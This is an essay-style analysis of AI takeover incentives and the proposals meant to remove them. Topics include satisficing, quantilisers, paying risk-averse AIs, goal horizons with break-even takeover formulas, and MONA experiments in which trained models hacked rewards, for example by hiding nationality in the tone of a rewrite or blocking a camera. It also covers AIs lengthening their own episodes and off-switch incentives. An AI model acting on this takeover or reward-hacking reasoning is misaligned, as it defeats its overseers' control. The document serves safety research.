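The strength of the insatiable preference matters too. Suppose the AI values one paperclip at 1 and each staple at some tiny amount *w*, and could make 10²⁰ staples after a takeover. The goal is unbounded for any positive *w*, but *q*\* depends on how large *w* is. If *w* is 10⁻¹², *q*\* is about one in a hundred million, and if *w* is 10⁻²², *q*\* is about 0.99. The claim that "all it takes is one" unsatisfied preference is therefore right about an AI that can take over with near certainty and without losing anything, but it overstates the danger of slight preferences in weaker AIs.

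Even an AI whose goals can be fully satisfied could be catastrophic if satisfying them takes enough resources. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI content with a few solar systems would start gathering material on Earth. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI.

### Stopping at good enough

If the trouble is that a maximiser never stops, an obvious remedy is to build something that does. A satisficer accepts any option above a threshold, so it won't pursue the last 0.000999 for its own sake. But consider a satisficer that wants one paperclip, has a threshold of 0.99 and could take over the world with a probability of 0.995:

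- Making the paperclip and stopping has an expected value of 0.999, which passes.
- Taking over has an expected value of 0.995 × 0.999999, or about 0.995, which also passes.

The rule permits the takeover without favouring it. A maximiser with the same goal would refuse, since 0.995 is below its break-even of 0.999. The satisficer's choice depends on something the rule doesn't specify, such as which acceptable plan its search finds first. Making a paperclip is a much shorter plan than conquering the world, so a search that begins with simple plans would probably find it first. This is somewhat reassuring, but some theorems about power-seeking cover satisficers as well as maximisers.

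The threshold also has to be low enough to reach by harmless means. If the AI that counts paperclips has to expect at least ten million of them, the million it can make honestly is too few, and the only plan that meets the threshold is a takeover with at least a one-in-ten-trillion chance of success.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied ways of limiting what AIs optimise for, argued that satisficers may become maximisers. One way for a satisficer to clear its threshold is to turn itself into a maximiser with the same goal, or to build one. By definition, the maximiser will do at least as well as any other policy open to it, so if any option clears the threshold, this one does too, unless making the change significantly worsens the outcome. The satisficer has no reason to prefer this option, but no reason to avoid it either, and a maximiser has no reason to change back. If there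 were a 0.1% chance of the change each time the satisficer made a plan, there would be about a 95% chance that it had happened after 3,000 plans.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with the example of a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant. Even someone who doesn't mind work much might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training could prevent this. Developers could penalise an AI for doing more than a problem requires, but they predict this would be a superficial fix that wouldn't last as the AI became able to do things like curing cancer. Their main reason is that a mind that pushes the world in some direction seems to them structurally simpler than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that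 pushes harder. This is a judgement based on their reading of past research, and they offer no experiment to support it.

A penalty for effort would make the enchanted broomstick stop adding buckets. The forum discussion *Laziness in AI* considers penalising the energy a plan uses, or the computation needed to find it. Any penalty above 0.000999 for conquering the world would deter the AI that wants one paperclip, but a penalty would have almost no effect on the AI that counts paperclips unless it were comparable to 10²⁰ paperclips. A penalty on the AI's own effort would also leave it free to build the servant.

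### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, which instead limits how far the AI's choices can depart from choices that people already consider fairly safe. It needs a *base distribution* γ, which assigns a probability to each action, such as the probability that a human worker would take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected value and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *r* of the probability in γ. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to γ. With *r* = 1 it imitates the worker, and as *r* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over everything the worker might conceivably do.

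This gives a bound on how much harm the quantiliser can do. It concentrates all of its choices on a fraction *r* of the base distribution, so its probability *Q*(*a*) of taking an action *a* can be at most γ(*a*)/*r*. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of each action, which is never negative. Then

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*r*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*) = E_γ[*c*]/*r*.

The quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/*r* times that of the base distribution. If a human worker would launch a takeover one time in a billion, a quantiliser that draws from the top 1% of the worker's actions would do so at most one time in ten million. The bound holds for any goal and even if nobody knows the cost function, so it covers kinds of harm the designers never thought of. A maximiser that counts paperclips would choose the takeover every time if it had better than a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of success, while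 a quantiliser with the same goal would still choose it at most one time in ten million.

The weak points are the base distribution and *r*. A worker with no idea how to cure a disease will almost never stumble on the actions that would cure it, so a quantiliser that had to find them would need a tiny *r*, and the bound would then allow almost anything. Plans with many steps create a similar problem. If the quantiliser picks each of ten steps separately with *r* = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Picking a whole plan at once avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reply to one reader described training a quantiliser as an open problem.

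### Risk aversion and payment

Forethought would leave the AI a maximiser and change the shape of what it values. Companies would train AIs to be *risk-averse in resources*, so that each extra dollar or hour of computing time is worth less to them than the one before, and then pay them for cooperating. The AI's final goal could be anything, including paperclips. The recommended value function for wealth *w* is

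*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

which starts at 0, rises steeply, and levels off just below 1. A larger α makes it level off sooner.

The break-even formula shows how this would work. Suppose that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one brings it so much that *S* is practically 1. People offer it *x* dollars to cooperate, and it thinks that they will pay with probability *p*. Then

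*q*\* = *p*(1 − e^(−α*x*)).

With α = 0.01 and *p* = 0.51, an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day when spread out over time, is enough to deter an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe from trying. An AI with linear values would demand more than half the universe to make the same decision.

However large the offer, *q*\* can't rise above *p*, so no payment will be enough if the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their word. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be in this position. It hopes that slightly weaker ones won't be, and that people could pay them to admit any misalignment and help with safety research.

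The value of α doesn't have to be exact. If it were ten thousand times smaller, the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for the work of a very capable AI. If α is too large, the AI becomes so risk-averse that it prefers small, safe thefts, such as a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that diminishing returns would also stop an AI from using up the world's resources to be sure that it had finished a task. Diminishing returns would make this less likely, but $394 is still worth only 0.98 to the AI out of a possible 1, and, as in Bostrom's paperclip case, a takeover that was certain to work would gain it the other 0.02.

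The function is also bounded above but not below. In one of Forethought's examples, the AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, and 2,000 red paperclips are so bad that it would give up an almost certain gain of a huge number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of that outcome. Such an AI might take over the world to rule out a disaster. The proposal's answer is that the AI could use its payment to soften a disaster it can't prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster, which a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels with a 50% chance of success, a 10% chance of disaster remains. If it cooperates and has a 51% chance of being paid, the chance of a disaster it can't soften is 20% × 49%, or 9.8%, so it cooperates. This depends on the AI being able to spend its payment usefully if the disaster happens, which some goals might not allow.

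The AI must also be risk-averse about everything it could gain from a takeover. Forethought considers paying AIs in points, which would cost nothing, but rejects this because an AI could be cautious about points and still value paperclips linearly. It conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about real resources would also constrain its deeper values, since an AI that cares linearly about paperclips and understands what money can buy would care linearly about money too. An AI that already had an ambitious goal and was hiding it could fake risk aversion during training.

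The largest uncertainty is whether caution about small bets would extend to a chance of ruling the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested how it chose when they were astronomically high. By Forethought's account, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly. This is encouraging, but a small model choosing between gambles it cannot act on is very different from an AI with a real opportunity to take over. One of the researchers, Elliott Thornley, also helped to write the proposal. In a forum discussion titled *Risk averse AIs*, a commenter said they would be surprised if current techniques could make risk aversion generalise to superintelligence, and the reply was that the proposal's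 proponents were unsure too.

### Giving AIs what they cheaply want

Some AIs might already want things that developers could provide using very few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from March 2026, starts from the possibility that training produces AIs that want high scores. A developer could give such an AI the top score on each task as long as nobody catches it undermining human control. If the AI wants the score to be used in an actual training update, the developer can run the update on a copy and never use the copy.

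The proposal includes a way to find out how much reward is enough. For a sample of real tasks, the developer offers the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. The right reward makes the AI roughly indifferent between the two. On a scale where the neutral outcome is 0 and the thing it wants most is 1, that reward puts *B* at 0.99. If a takeover could bring the AI nothing better than that cheap thing, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99%. Distrust lowers this threshold, so an AI that thinks there is an 80% chance of the developer keeping its word would rebel at any chance of success above about 79%.

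One of the main drawbacks Redwood Research sees in satisfying an AI's easily satisfied motives is that the AI might also have ambitious ones. If its motives were 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious, satisfying the first group might leave the ambitious ones to drive its behaviour. It would still make takeover less attractive. Suppose the easily satisfied part is worth up to 0.9 and the ambitious part up to 0.1, and only a takeover can satisfy the ambitious part. If the AI already has half of what the easily satisfied part wants, takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 0.45. Satisfying 99% of that part raises the threshold to about 0.89, because the AI has more to lose. But the AI might still quietly do bad safety research if it thinks nobody will notice, and it would now have less to distract it from that. And if the ambitious part valued every additional paperclip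 equally, the 90% and 10% weights would matter little, because the possible gain from takeover would again far outweigh everything else.

Redwood Research thinks the biggest obstacle at present is probably finding out which of an AI's wants are easy to satisfy. It tried the offer twice on Claude Opus 4.6, which largely denied having hidden preferences of this kind, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Two trials are too few to tell whether it has any. Satisfying an AI's wants could also make it less useful, since an AI that already has almost everything it wants may stop trying after a few failures. Training could restore the effort, but it might do so by making the AI care more about the small bonus for doing well, and then the easily provided reward would no longer satisfy it.

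### Does the goal also have to stay the same?

The break-even formula describes one decision, so it applies whether the goal comes from a single prompt or persists across contexts. The goal only has to last long enough for the AI to carry out the takeover and use what it gains. The remedies need some things to remain constant, but usually not the AI's final goal.

| Remedy | What it assumes about the shape of the goal | What must stay constant |
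|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Some harmless option clears the threshold | The stopping rule, including when the AI modifies itself or builds other AIs |
| Quantilising | Nothing | The method of choosing, and the safety of the base distribution in every setting where the AI works |
| Risk aversion with payment | Value levels off early for everything that a takeover could bring | The attitude to risk, from small bets to world takeover |
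| Satisfying cheap preferences | The AI can be almost fully satisfied at low cost | The low cost of satisfying the AI, for as long as it is in use |

Forethought says the AI's preferences can be messy and depend on context, as long as it generally prefers a likely salary to an unlikely conquest. Whether copies of the AI share a goal affects only the total cost. Paying one instance is enough to keep all of them cooperative if each cares as much about money going to the others as about its own, but if each cares only about itself, every instance needs its own 10 cents a day. Because the sums are small, Forethought proposes paying them all.

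A developer can satisfy an AI's modest preferences more easily when they don't persist across tasks. Redwood Research's procedure assumes that the developer can satisfy the AI separately on each task, which allows many small, honest experiments. If every instance wanted the developer to store the model's weights permanently, the developer would have only one such decision to make and couldn't honestly offer it repeatedly at different odds. The developer would have to ask the AI what it wanted, or pose hypothetical choices, and then decide whether to believe the answers. Redwood Research also warns that an AI that starts out caring only about its current task might develop longer-term aims while in use, and a high score on each task might then no longer satisfy it.

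## The view that the danger is a long goal horizon

Taking over the world takes time, and power is useless to an AI if it comes after the period its goal covers. If a long horizon is what makes an AI dangerous, developers would only need to keep the horizon short, and could leave the goal unbounded and the same in every context. For example, an AI whose goal was to have as many paperclips as possible by six o'clock this evening would probably spend the afternoon making them rather than trying to seize power.

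The strongest argument for this view is Carlsmith's requirement of an adequate horizon, from *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. The requirement also applies to smaller grabs for power. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith imagines an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. More computing power would help, but the AI might not have time to hack into other computers to get it.

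### How far ahead an AI would have to look

Suppose an AI produces one unit of output a day. A takeover is certain to succeed, takes *D* days in which the AI produces nothing, and then multiplies its daily output by *M*. If the AI has a hard deadline and cares only about the next *H* days, honest work yields *H* units and a takeover yields *M*(*H* − *D*). The takeover pays if *M*(*H* − *D*) > *H*, which rearranges to

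*H* > *MD*/(*M* − 1).

If a takeover lasts a year and multiplies output by ten, the AI has to care about roughly the next 406 days. It spends 365 of them on the takeover and needs about 41 more to make up for the lost output. If the takeover lasts one day, it only has to care about the next 1.1 days.

An AI's concern might instead fade gradually. With a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1, each day's output counts γ times as much as the previous day's. Honest work that continues indefinitely is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A takeover delays all output by *D* days and multiplies it by *M*, which makes it worth γ^*D* × *M*/(1 − γ). It pays if

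γ^*D* × *M* > 1.

The half-life of the AI's concern is the number of days after which output counts for half as much. The takeover is worthwhile for the AI only if the half-life exceeds *D*/log₂*M*.

| Length of takeover | Output multiplied by | Deadline must be later than | Half-life must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 10 | 406 days | 110 days |
| 365 days | 1,000 | 365.4 days | 37 days |
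| 30 days | 10 | 33 days | 9 days |
| 1 day | 10 | 1.1 days | 7 hours |

A more capable AI can take over faster, so takeover can be worthwhile for it even with a shorter horizon. If it can also do more with what it gains, the horizon it needs becomes much shorter if it discounts the future, but only slightly shorter if its goal has a deadline, because it can't use those gains if the deadline passes before the takeover is complete.

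The multiplier also depends on how bounded the goal is. Suppose a takeover would raise production from a million paperclips a day to 10²⁰. If the AI values every paperclip equally, *M* is 10¹⁴, and a half-life of about eight days is enough to make a year-long takeover worthwhile. If it values each day's production by its logarithm, *M* is only 20/6, and the half-life has to exceed 210 days. A takeover can therefore be worthwhile for an AI with an unbounded goal even if it discounts the future steeply.

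So far the takeover has been certain to succeed. If it succeeds with probability *q* and failure leaves the AI with nothing, *qM* takes the place of *M*. An AI with a 1% chance of increasing its output a thousandfold needs the same half-life as one that is certain of a tenfold increase, about 110 days. The break-even success probability is

*q*\* = 1/(γ^*D* × *M*).

For a year-long takeover with a tenfold gain, this is 20% if the half-life is one year, about 11% if it is ten years, and 10% if the AI doesn't discount the future. Lengthening the half-life beyond a few years therefore has little further effect. Concern for the remote future would matter more if the gain kept growing, as it might for an AI that could spread to other planets.

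A fixed deadline also gets closer every day. An AI that cares only about output before a date 500 days away has a reason to start the year-long takeover in the first 94 days, but not after that. An AI that always cares about the next 500 days has that reason no matter which day it is.

### How far ahead AIs are likely to look

Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often rely on the assumption that an AI will care about the entire future of the *lightcone*, the part of the universe that events here and now can affect. The usual reason for expecting AIs to have long horizons is that people will want them to do long tasks, such as making money over the next year. But that is only a reason to expect a horizon about as long as the task, unless people deliberately train AIs to care about the whole future. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether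 they will.

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that he sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unbounded horizons. People don't typically want an AI that makes them as much money as possible over all time. Many useful tasks are also too short to give even a very competent AI a reason to acquire resources on a large scale. But some tasks are longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. When Carlsmith discusses dangerous AI agents in the rest of the series, he generally means ones that look more than a month ahead.

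On the figures above, horizons like these could be long enough to make a takeover worthwhile. Five years is plenty of time for a takeover that takes one year, and a 30-day deadline leaves room for one that takes up to 27 days if it then multiplies output by ten. The classic arguments therefore rest on a much stronger assumption than they need. Carlsmith's criticism counts against the claim that AIs will care about the distant future, but an AI that cared only about the next few years could still have a reason to take over.

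The same problem affects Katja Grace's use of the time horizon in her list of counterarguments, written for AI Impacts. She argues that maximising gives an agent a reason to alter the universe drastically only if it values very distant outcomes enough compared with near ones. Someone who mostly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. She also observes that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a century ahead, so there may be little economic incentive to build AIs with very long-term goals. If so, the world might fill with AIs that resemble today's short-termist institutions and people but are cleverer.

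The chess example is convincing because a game lasts a few hours at most. The comparison with people is less reassuring, because a goal for several years ahead is well past the 406-day threshold. Whether a world of capable AIs with short-term goals would be safe depends on how quickly one of them could take over. As AIs become faster and more capable, a time horizon that is short enough to be safe now could become long enough to be dangerous.

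AIs might also acquire long horizons that nobody intended. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that developers train to be harmless, and that comes to interpret this as minimising harm even in the distant future. A commenter under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued more broadly that developers will explicitly train AIs to care about the law, common-sense ethics and avoiding harm to people, all of which involve some concerns with no time limit. This is true, but a permanent rule against causing harm, like the rule against lying, gives an AI no reason to gain power. It would have such a reason only if it wanted the future to contain as little harm as possible.

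Carlsmith mentions an exotic case in which an AI with a very short horizon could still contribute to a takeover. The AI might suspect that it is in a simulation where it will soon receive a reward or punishment depending on whether it helps another AI gain power. He considers such cases fairly marginal. They also require another AI that is seeking to take over, and that AI would presumably have a longer horizon.

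### Long projects without far-sighted training

If long horizons are dangerous, one response is to train AIs only on short tasks. The commenter under *Two Tales of AI Takeover* who recommended short, checkable episodes contrasted a safe and a dangerous way to train an AI to design buildings. In the safe way, the AI gets an hour of computing time to produce a structural plan that will pass review. In the dangerous way, it puts up the building and is penalised if the building falls down within ten years. Violet Hour agreed that sufficiently long training episodes increase the risk of an existential catastrophe.

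The safe version relies on a reviewer who can tell today whether a building is likely to stand for ten years. *Myopic training* takes this idea further by applying it to every step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come later in the episode as well as for its immediate reward, so it favours actions that maximise

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Myopic training sets γ to zero, so that only *r*₁ counts. On its own, this would often produce an AI that ignores anything useful that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, solve this problem by adding a second reward to each step. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, has an overseer estimate how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The AI learns to maximise

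immediate reward + approval

for the current step and nothing beyond it. The overseer can look years ahead, but the estimate mustn't depend on observing what the action actually leads to. An AI trained in this way could carry out a long project by taking one step after another that the overseer considers promising.

The Google DeepMind researchers designed MONA to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. They focus on multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. A takeover plan that began with harmless-looking preparations would have the same structure. MONA's *optimisation horizon* is how far ahead training looks when it assigns credit. This differs from the goal horizon of the resulting AI, and a short optimisation horizon may not produce a short goal horizon.

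### What happened in the MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then the code to be tested. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers made it worse by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected what it learned.

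In the loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

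The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied the optimisation horizon. The fully myopic agent learned the intended behaviour, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

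These results show quite clearly that a short optimisation horizon can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack. The researchers also prove that, at each step, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not those of later steps. However, they built all three settings to contain a multi-step hack, two of the tasks were only two steps long, and none of the agents had an opportunity to seize power or do anything similar.

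The method also has some significant limits:

- It does nothing about hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.
- A step has to be too small to contain a dangerous act, and very capable AIs might need very short steps.
- The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.
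- An AI could have motives that its rewards don't directly encourage. MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that the AI won't do it.
- The AI won't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of its best moves at first looked like a blunder to top players, and MONA would probably have prevented it from learning such moves.

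The last limit matters commercially because a developer who uses MONA may give up performance that a competitor keeps. The researchers recommend against using MONA on current systems, where they think monitoring is enough, and see it as preparation for AIs whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

The source of the approval turned out to be crucial. In one version of the loan experiment, the overseer had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based its approval on the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time for the frozen copy to use. The more approval depends on real outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. Even approval based on a prediction market could have this problem, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without anyone telling the overseer why.

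Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this with approval from learned models, which are closer to what developers would have in practice. In the data released with MONA, a small neural network hacked the reward 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and 0% of the time under MONA with perfect approval. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The absence of hacking isn't very informative, since an agent that usually fails at a simple task may also fail to find a more complicated way of cheating. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

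The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the ways to reduce deception by AI agents. It attributes part of the problem to rewarding only the final result of a long task, which leaves the steps in between unconstrained. MONA is meant to replace this kind of training, but developers who want AIs to complete long projects have an obvious reason to use it.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise in which training counts rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores later ones, unlike discounting, where the influence of later rewards falls smoothly. The takeover calculation suggests that this difference could matter if AIs' goals took the same form. With a hard cut-off shorter than the takeover, no gain would be large enough to make the takeover worthwhile. With discounting at a half-life of one week, a year-long takeover would still be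 worthwhile if it multiplied output by more than about 5 × 10¹⁵, a large factor but not obviously out of reach for an AI with an unbounded goal.

### Could an AI make its own episode longer?

Another commenter under *Two Tales of AI Takeover* doubted that a short horizon would protect anyone, because an AI that can hack can make its episode as long as it likes. In the commenter's example, an AI that cares about nothing after its episode uses the first half to build a second AI. The second AI takes over the universe, then spends a trillion years working out the best possible ending for the episode.

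Whether the first AI would want this depends on what exactly its goal is:

- If it wants as much reward as possible *by six o'clock*, delaying the end of the episode gains it nothing, because reward after six is worthless to it.
- If it wants as much reward as possible *before the episode ends*, whenever that is, every extra hour is worth having. It has a reason to keep the episode going for ever.
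- If it wants the best possible *final score*, extra time is useful only if it improves the score. An AI that is already 95% sure of full marks can gain at most the remaining 5%, so it resembles the AI that wants a single paperclip.

The objection is therefore strongest for an AI that wants to accumulate reward until the episode ends. Such an AI looks short-sighted only because someone else controls when the episode ends. The original episode would still have to be long enough for the AI to get a first extension. Few AIs could complete a takeover during a two-minute conversation, but changing a time limit in a settings file might take only seconds. The AI could then use the extra time to arrange a longer extension, and repeat this until it had enough time for a takeover.

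Camera Dropbox contains a small version of this behaviour. The camera ends the episode, so an agent that blocks it is prolonging the episode to collect a second reward. Each extra step reduced the agent's reward by 0.01, but the second box added 1, so the delay increased its total reward. The fully myopic agent had no reason to do this because the second reward came at a later step. The environment also had a limit of 50 steps that no agent could change, so the result doesn't show that an agent would tamper with a clock outside its task.

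Testing might not reveal which kind of goal an AI has. If every training episode ends on time, an AI whose goal is reward by six o'clock behaves the same as one whose goal is reward until the episode ends. If an AI finds a way to delay the end of an episode during training and earns more reward as a result, training will reinforce the delay. Developers could avoid this by ignoring any reward after a fixed time and making sure the AI can't tamper with the clock.

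An AI that cares only about a fixed period has a reason to keep operating until that period ends, just as an AI fetching coffee has a reason to keep operating until it has fetched it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect rewards over a limited number of rounds but have to stop early if their budget runs out. An agent's value for the future then includes a term for being able to continue, so it sometimes prefers a safe action to one with a higher expected reward.

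But a short horizon can also make an agent reckless near the end. In one of their examples, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who will leave if their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. That satisfaction is at 10, with one round left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20, for an expected gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100, for an expected gain of 4.5. But the assistant can lose no more than the 10 it has, so it values the moderate answer at 8 and the detailed one at 9. It therefore gives the detailed answer, and the user bears the rest of any loss.

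## The view that the danger is caring about the world outside the task

A chess engine has the same goal in every game and always plays the move it rates highest. Yet engines have become far stronger than any human player without threatening anyone. On the view discussed here, this is because an engine's goal ranks only positions on a board. A goal becomes dangerous when it ranks states of the whole world, because an AI can then use power over the world to bring about states that rank higher.

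To pick a move, a chess engine lists the legal moves, searches the possible replies to each, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Making this kind of engine more capable only makes it better at chess. A faster processor would let it search further, but buying one isn't a legal move, so the engine never evaluates that option.

### Two ways of wanting to win

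Playing chess can also be a dangerous goal. The engineer Eric Drexler recalls in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed this out in a conversation around 1990. A machine whose goal is to play the best possible chess could have a reason to turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

The engine chooses the legal move that leads to the best position, whereas Minsky's machine picks whichever action in the world would most improve its chess, which could include buying processors. An AI that can act in the world likewise has a reason to acquire computers if its goal is to calculate pi indefinitely. A narrow subject is therefore not enough to make a goal safe. The engine is harmless because it neither ranks outcomes outside the board nor considers anything outside the board as a means.

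Even then, training might teach a program to interfere with its surroundings. One forum commenter imagines a chess program whose search uses up all of a computer's memory, so the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search more positions and win more often, so training reinforces filling the memory early in the game. The program would take resources from other programs without representing them. A cap on memory would prevent this, and such a program could hardly plan a takeover, since the plan would have to refer to people and machines missing from its model.

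### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

One argument for expecting capable AIs to care about the world starts from the premise that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each thing the agent ranks. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2017 with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on. The customer could avoid wasting money by ranking the pizzas consistently.

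In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that the example assumes the customer cares which pizza they end up with. Perhaps they just enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. In that case they are buying cheap entertainment, and their behaviour serves their preferences very well.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had argued in 2018 that this kind of reinterpretation is always available. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next action, and define

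*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot's policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Over a run of *n* steps the robot scores *n*, and any robot that acts differently scores less. The twitching robot therefore maximises this function perfectly, and a function can be built in the same way for any other policy. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between consistent choice and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also defends a connection, though a force towards goals is weaker than a proof that every capable agent has goals.

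If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't tell whether an AI is dangerous just from knowing that it maximises one. We also need to know what the function ranges over. Shah's function rewards the robot only for doing what it does anyway, so the robot has no use for money or protection. But if its utility were the total number of twitches in the world, it would have a reason to guard against breaking down and to build more robots.

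Both robots might look the same until one of them had a chance to gain resources. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* therefore distinguishes a system whose behaviour we can describe afterwards with a utility function from a system that works by optimising a fixed one. The usual predictions about power-seeking apply only to the second kind of system, and only if its function rewards something that power can provide.

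### Future states and ways of acting

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of preference. An agent with *preferences over future states* compares plans by how the world will be after they are finished, typically long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes originally called these *preferences over trajectories* (whole courses of events), but dropped the term because it confused readers.

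Byrnes's example of a preference over future states is that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips. His example of the other kind is that humans will remain in control. The word "remain" is essential, because an AI could ensure that humans *end up* in control by seizing power now and handing it back much later. In a later exchange under *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Byrnes also counts a preference about the universe in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 as one over future states, so long as events during the plan itself play no big role in the agent's decision.

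Byrnes suggests building an AI that has both kinds of preference. It would score each plan for paperclips and for human control, then combine the scores. Suppose an honest factory scores 0.3 for paperclips and 1 for control, while a takeover scores 1 and 0. If control has weight *w* and paperclips have weight 1 − *w*, the AI prefers the factory when

0.3(1 − *w*) + *w* > 1 − *w*,

which means that *w* must exceed about 0.41. These invented scores have a ceiling. If the paperclip score kept rising with the number of paperclips, a large enough takeover would outweigh any fixed weight on control below 1. Byrnes leaves room for more complicated ways of combining the scores, and a rule that rejected every plan with a low control score would avoid this problem.

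Giving an agent preferences over trajectories instead of states does not by itself make it safer. One commenter objects that trajectories are still events in the physical world, and cites Alex Turner's finding that preferences over them would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. For example, the restaurant customer would have a reason to buy every restaurant if they wanted waiters to run as much as possible over the whole of history. A rule against lying is also a preference over trajectories, but it gives no such reason.

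The same commenter raises a difficulty about off-switches. Suppose an AI would rather turn off than stay on when someone presses the switch. It also has to rank the case in which nobody presses it. If it ranks that case higher, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, and if it ranks it lower, it has a reason to make them press it. People want the AI to turn off *because* they tried to turn it off. That causal link depends on what would happen whether or not they press the switch, so a ranking of actual events doesn't easily capture it.

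Another critic asked Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as mathematics in a toy environment, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the problem much more concretely and failed. Byrnes replied that nobody can formalise "going to the football game" either, yet people plan around it. He had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research was doomed, not to present a working plan, and he said he was somewhat more sceptical of the research than he had been two years earlier. The example of people shows that an agent can have both kinds of preference, but it doesn't show that an AI far more capable than people would keep both.

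### AI as a set of services

Drexler proposes building AIs that perform tasks with natural limits instead. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he describes AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts this kind of bounded service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

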